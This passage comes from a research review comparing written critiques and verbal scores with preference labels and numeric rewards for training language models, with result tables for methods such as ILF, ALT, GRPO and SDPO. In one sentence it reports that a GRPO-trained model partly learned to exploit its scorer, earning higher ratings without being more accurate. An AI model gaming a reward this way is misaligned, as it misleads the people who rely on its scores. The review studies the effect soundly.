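| Scheurer and colleagues | Human labels | Same | Same | Unknown | Different | 1 and 64 | Same |
| CH-Wang and colleagues | Human labels | Same | Same | 9% apart | Nearly the same | Same | Same |
| Abadal Lloret and colleagues (summaries) | Reward-model scores | Fewer for ALT | Same | Different | Same | Same | Same |
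| Luo and colleagues | A language model's scores | Same | Same | Similar | Same | Same | Same |
| Song and colleagues | Scalar rewards | Same | Different | Different | Same | Same | Same |
| Hübotter and colleagues | Right-or-wrong rewards | Same | Same | Similar | Same | Same | Same |

The most tightly controlled experiments use no human labels and get nearly all of their feedback text from models or programs. They help show whether a model can learn more from text than from a number, but not whether a developer should pay annotators for critiques or for labels.

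### Critiques and labels from the same annotators

In the main ILF experiment, Scheurer and colleagues collected 5,000 labels and 5,000 critiques from the same people on the same posts.

The researchers used the labels to train a reward model based on OPT, Meta's open 13-billion-parameter model. They trained it to output "Yes" when asked whether a preferred summary was excellent and "No" for a rejected one, which gave more accurate predictions than the usual training method. At test time, OpenAI's text-davinci-001 generated 64 summaries of each post and the reward model selected one. The researchers chose this method, called best-of-64 sampling, over reinforcement learning because it is simpler and often performs about as well.

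People then compared the summaries of 698 new posts with those by the paid writers:

| Source of the summary | Win rate against paid writers |
|---|---|
| text-davinci-001, no further training | 22.5% |
| GPT-3 finetuned on initial summaries | 27.3% |
| GPT-3 finetuned on human summaries | 28.9% |
| GPT-3 finetuned on refinements (ILF) | 31.3% |
| text-davinci-001, best of 64 | Higher than all of the above |
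| ILF model, best of 64 | 50.8%, in a separate evaluation |

These win rates are low partly because the paid writers were good. People preferred these writers' summaries to Reddit users' summaries 72% of the time.

Labels beat critiques in this experiment, but the label-based system had 64 attempts at each summary and the ILF model had one. The label-based system also used a different model, text-davinci-001, to write its summaries. That probably didn't give it an advantage, since a single summary from text-davinci-001 won less often than one from any of the GPT-3 models finetuned on 5,000 examples.

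The comparison did not use the best method for either kind of feedback. ILF was designed to be repeated but ran for only one round, and the preference labels were not used to finetune the policy. A fairer test would have finetuned a model on the best-of-64 summaries, or trained one with reinforcement learning against the reward model, and then had it write one summary per post, as the ILF model did.

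The 50.8% result comes from using both kinds of feedback, with the reward model choosing among 64 summaries from the ILF model. Scheurer and colleagues take it as a sign that models learn different things from critiques and labels. They may be right, but the separate evaluation used different comparison summaries, and the ILF model's win rate had varied by almost five points between rounds of judging. The researchers also didn't try best-of-64 sampling with the GPT-3 model finetuned on human summaries, which was nearly as good as the ILF model. Sampling that way might also have brought it close to 50%, in which case the critiques would explain little of the result.

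### A comparison at nearly equal cost

No study from 2025 or 2026 has been found in which the same annotators spent exactly equal time on each kind of feedback. The closest one found is by CH-Wang and colleagues, whose annotators took only 9% longer to compare two answers when they also marked what they liked and disliked. Llama 3.1 8B wrote the answers and then rewrote the disliked passages one at a time.

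The researchers trained the same model on several kinds of preference pairs made from these data. They report Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players. A 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time.

| Training data | Preference pairs | Elo, human judges | Elo, GPT-4 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1383 | 1355 |
| Imitation of the final rewrites | 0 | 1377 | 1353 |
| Annotators' choices between two answers | 277 | 1465 | 1376 |
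| First edit preferred to the original | 277 | 1525 | 1435 |
| Final rewrite preferred to the original | 277 | 1612 | 1617 |
| Each edit preferred to the previous version | 277 | 1620 | 1602 |
| Each edit preferred to the previous version | 1,303 | 1634 | 1629 |

With 277 pairs each, the model trained on final rewrites scores 147 points higher than the one trained on annotators' choices, which corresponds to winning about 70% of the time. The extra pairs in the last row made little difference, so the advantage doesn't come mainly from getting several pairs out of each annotation.

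The human evaluation was small, with 263 comparisons on 40 prompts across seven models. The 95% confidence interval for the gap between annotators' choices and the best method is 4 to 247 points, which corresponds to an expected win rate of 51% to 81%. GPT-4's 2,898 comparisons give a range of 207 to 291 points for the same gap.

This is the best evidence that feedback beyond the label is worth collecting from people, but there are reasons for caution. Annotators mostly ticked reasons instead of writing them. Before training on edits, the models went through a round of imitation, though imitation alone didn't help. And there were only 277 labels, while preference training often uses many thousands, so the gap could shrink with more data.

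The experiment also did not test Llama rewriting its answers without feedback. In the ILF experiment, such rewrites achieved about two thirds of the improvement seen in the refinements, so some of the gain here could come from rewriting itself. The structure of the pairs may also contribute. Unlike two answers sampled separately, an answer and its edited version differ mainly in the passage the annotator disliked, so even a training method that doesn't use the annotator's explanation can learn from the contrast.

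In their 2023 paper on critique and revision, Jin and colleagues didn't train a preference model or any other model on labels, so the paper doesn't offer a third comparison with human labels. They argue that their success with 1,000 or fewer examples implies that models learn more easily from detailed critiques than from pairwise labels. But their results show only that critiques can work with little data, and labels might have done so too. Just and colleagues trained models on the same labelled pairs with and without rationales, and the rationales helped, but a language model wrote them.

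### When the text is only a score in words

ALT works much like the feedback-conditional policy, but it uses a description of the answer's quality instead of a comment. Abadal Lloret and colleagues compared ALT with PPO (proximal policy optimization), the reinforcement learning algorithm that OpenAI used in its summarization project.

The feedback text in these comparisons came from automated scores rather than human writers. In the toxicity test, Google's Perspective API scored GPT-2's continuations for toxicity, and the researchers converted the scores into five phrases from "very toxic" to "nontoxic". In the summarization test, a reward model trained on human preference labels scored the summaries, and the five descriptions ran from "Horrible" to "Excellent". The model being finetuned therefore received slightly less information than a numerical score would have given it.

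ALT still produced less toxic text than PPO. When it wrote 25 continuations of a prompt, the most toxic one scored 0.082 on average, against 0.218 for PPO. This probably overstates the gap, because the PPO figure comes from earlier papers that used an older version of the scoring API. Quark, another method in the comparison, scored 0.196 in its original paper and 0.148 when rescored for the ALT paper. A similar proportional reduction would put PPO at about 0.165, still twice ALT's score.

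On summaries, GPT-4 preferred ALT to PPO exactly half the time. ALT used about 19,000 prompts and PPO 116,000, hence the claim that ALT needs only about 20% of the data. But ALT wrote 96 summaries for every prompt and trained on ten of them, so it used fewer prompts but not necessarily less compute. Its summaries were about a third shorter than PPO's.

The comparison with Quark is more revealing than the one with PPO because Quark and ALT received the same information. Both use the same five levels, but Quark represents them with new tokens that have no meaning to the model before training. On summaries, Quark won 36% of comparisons against PPO, and ALT won 50%. ALT's advantage presumably comes from the model already knowing what "Excellent" means, so words can be a better format for a training signal even when they add no information to the score.

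The model did much worse when GPT-3.5 wrote comments without a fixed list of phrases. It won 33% of comparisons with PPO and 51% with its own starting model, so it had learned almost nothing useful. GPT-3.5 sometimes contradicted itself about the same summary. It was more consistent in a dialogue test, where it chose among four phrases such as "Harmless and very helpful". After 20 rounds, the model trained on these phrases gave fewer harmful answers than a model trained with DPO on Anthropic's preference data, and was almost as helpful. However, GPT-3.5 also classified the answers in the test, which favours the model that had trained on its classifications.

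### Text against scalar rewards

Work from 2025 and 2026 mostly uses GRPO as the rival. These are the main results, in percent correct:

| Method and tasks | Before training | GRPO | With text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback-conditional policy, five mathematics benchmarks | 27.0 | 38.4 | 38.7 |
| Feedback-conditional policy, three general reasoning benchmarks | 38.7 | 43.9 | 47.8 |
| RLTF-FM, truth-teller puzzles | 5.8 | 37.3 | 88.0 |
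| RLTF-FM, shortest-path problems | 3.4 | 38.5 | 90.5 |
| RLTF-FM, 500 mathematics problems | 37.6 | 52.6 | 56.7 |
| SDPO, programming contests | 27.9 | 41.2 | 48.8 |

Luo and colleagues matched the source of the feedback most closely, by having GPT-5-nano write comments and give a numerical score in the same response. The feedback-conditional policy learned from the comments and GRPO learned from the scores, and they tied on mathematics. The policy scored five points higher than GRPO on one year's AIME, a mathematics contest, and almost six points lower on the next year's. Its average fell to 35.3% when each round of training used fewer prompts.

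The feedback-conditional policy's lead over GRPO on general reasoning mostly disappears when both have two training stages. GRPO in the table has only one, but it reached 47.5% when it followed a first stage of finetuning on correct answers.

So comments much more detailed than a score gave no measurable advantage in accuracy. One reason may be that correctness is nearly all that counts on these benchmarks, and a score can convey it. Luo and colleagues report one possible benefit of comments. Later in training, GPT-5-nano gave GRPO's answers higher scores than the other policy's, although GRPO's answers were no more accurate. This suggests that GRPO had partly learned to exploit the scorer.

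How a method uses text feedback can matter more than whether it has any. When the researchers trained the same starting model to write GPT-5-nano's comments, its accuracy on mathematics fell from 27.0% to 9.1%. RLTF-FM also trains a model to write critiques, but alongside reinforcement learning, and it has the largest gains in the table.

Those gains are hard to interpret because the two methods used different information. Song and colleagues used critiques from a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters to train a Llama model with 8 billion, while single-attempt GRPO used only rewards. The much larger model may be able to solve a puzzle and explain how in its critique. The study has no baseline that imitates the larger model's own solutions, so it doesn't show whether critiques are a particularly good way to transfer that ability.

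Two-attempt GRPO also had access to the critiques, but its first answers were no better on most of the puzzles, so access alone was not enough. On creative writing, where language models scored the stories from 1 to 10, RLTF-SD averaged 8.80 on one benchmark and 6.71 on another, compared with 6.83 and 5.92 for single-attempt GRPO.

The best-controlled of these experiments tested SDPO on programming contests. GRPO's reward and SDPO's error messages come from running the same tests, and neither method uses a larger model. Hübotter and colleagues found that SDPO reached GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many generated answers. Agrawal and colleagues later ran both methods on the same benchmark, and SDPO again did better, scoring 46.7% to GRPO's 40.5%.

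SDPO also learns from the model's own correct programs, but in the ablation described earlier, it reached only 42.6% with these alone, barely more than GRPO. Most of its advantage on programming therefore seems to depend on the error messages.

On science questions and tool use, SDPO had no error messages and learned only from its correct answers. It averaged 70.2% against GRPO's 66.6%, a gain from self-distillation without any language feedback. The gain was uneven across the ten combinations of five subjects and two models. Chemistry with Olmo 3 accounts for about 70% of the total advantage, and GRPO scored higher in three combinations.

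Results also vary between runs. On biology with Qwen3-8B, SDPO scored 56.8% in the original paper and 63.6% when Agrawal and colleagues repeated the experiment. Both teams allowed five hours of training, so different hardware may explain some of the change. Given this variation, a difference of two or three points in one subject is weak evidence that one method is better.

These results may not hold for pairwise labels. A program test gives an exact reward for the quality that matters. A label is noisier and doesn't explain the preference, so written feedback may add more to labels than to exact rewards. But labels also have an advantage over right-or-wrong rewards, because a judge can still say which of two wrong answers is better.

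### Using both

Developers can use both kinds of feedback together. RLTF-FM combines critiques with scalar rewards, and reward models trained on written reasons usually learn from labels too.

Hübotter and colleagues tested a direct combination of GRPO and SDPO on programming problems:

training signal = 0.9 × GRPO signal + 0.1 × SDPO signal

GRPO's signal is less detailed than SDPO's, but it doesn't depend on whether the model has understood the feedback. Combining the two worked significantly better than SDPO alone with the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, but slightly worse with stronger models such as Qwen3-8B. An exact reward seems to help a model that often misreads feedback, while a model that reads feedback well loses some of the detail.

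The ILF result suggests another way to combine the two kinds of feedback, using critiques to improve the policy's answers and preference labels to train the model that selects among them. The missing baselines make it impossible to tell how much each part contributed.

### Where language feedback helps most and least

The gains are largest on puzzles and programs, where a critique can point to a broken rule or a failed test, and smaller on contest mathematics. Song and colleagues also found larger gains when the test resembled the training tasks. Their models, trained on stories, improved more on a test of stories than on one that covered other kinds of writing.

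The evidence on everyday writing is mixed. Jin and colleagues divided their 80 test prompts into eight categories and had GPT-4 compare ChatGPT's answers with their model's revisions of them. The revisions were better on common-sense questions, general knowledge, role play, counterfactual questions and generic requests. They were not better on writing tasks, code and mathematics, or rough numerical estimates. When a revision lost, it had often shortened the answer or removed its lists, changes that some users would prefer. Each category had ten prompts, so these results are only a rough guide.

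Larger models benefit more from natural-language feedback. Jin and colleagues found that after training on 800 critiques and revisions, models with 6, 20 and 40 billion parameters improved their own answers in 65.0%, 74.7% and 81.6% of comparisons. The three models come from different families, so size may not be the only cause. But SDPO's advantage over GRPO also grows with model size within a single family, Qwen3.

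Small models can still learn from very simple text. GPT-2 Large, with fewer than a billion parameters, learned well from phrases such as "slightly toxic". The six-billion-parameter model in the ALT summarization test learned from single words but not from GPT-3.5's free-form comments. Either the comments were too inconsistent or the model was too weak to use them, and the experiment doesn't show which.

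Text feedback has the clearest advantage over right-or-wrong rewards on problems the model rarely solves. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, all eight attempts in a group fail about 92% of the time (0.99⁸ ≈ 0.92), which leaves GRPO no difference in reward to learn from. In line with this, Hübotter and colleagues found that SDPO's advantage was largest on medium and hard programming problems.

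SDPO was also tested on individual problems that the original model had less than a 3% chance of solving in 64 attempts. The model made an attempt, trained on the feedback and tried again. To reach the same chance of success, it needed about a third as many attempts as either sampling repeatedly from the original model or keeping earlier attempts and feedback in the conversation without any training.

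Agrawal and colleagues trained on 738 mathematics problems that a small Qwen3 model had failed in all 512 attempts. GRPO did not change the models' performance. DistIL, their self-distillation method, improved it, but DistIL learned from full worked solutions, which are demonstrations and not critiques. A critique that only says where an attempt went wrong might not be enough for problems this far beyond the model.
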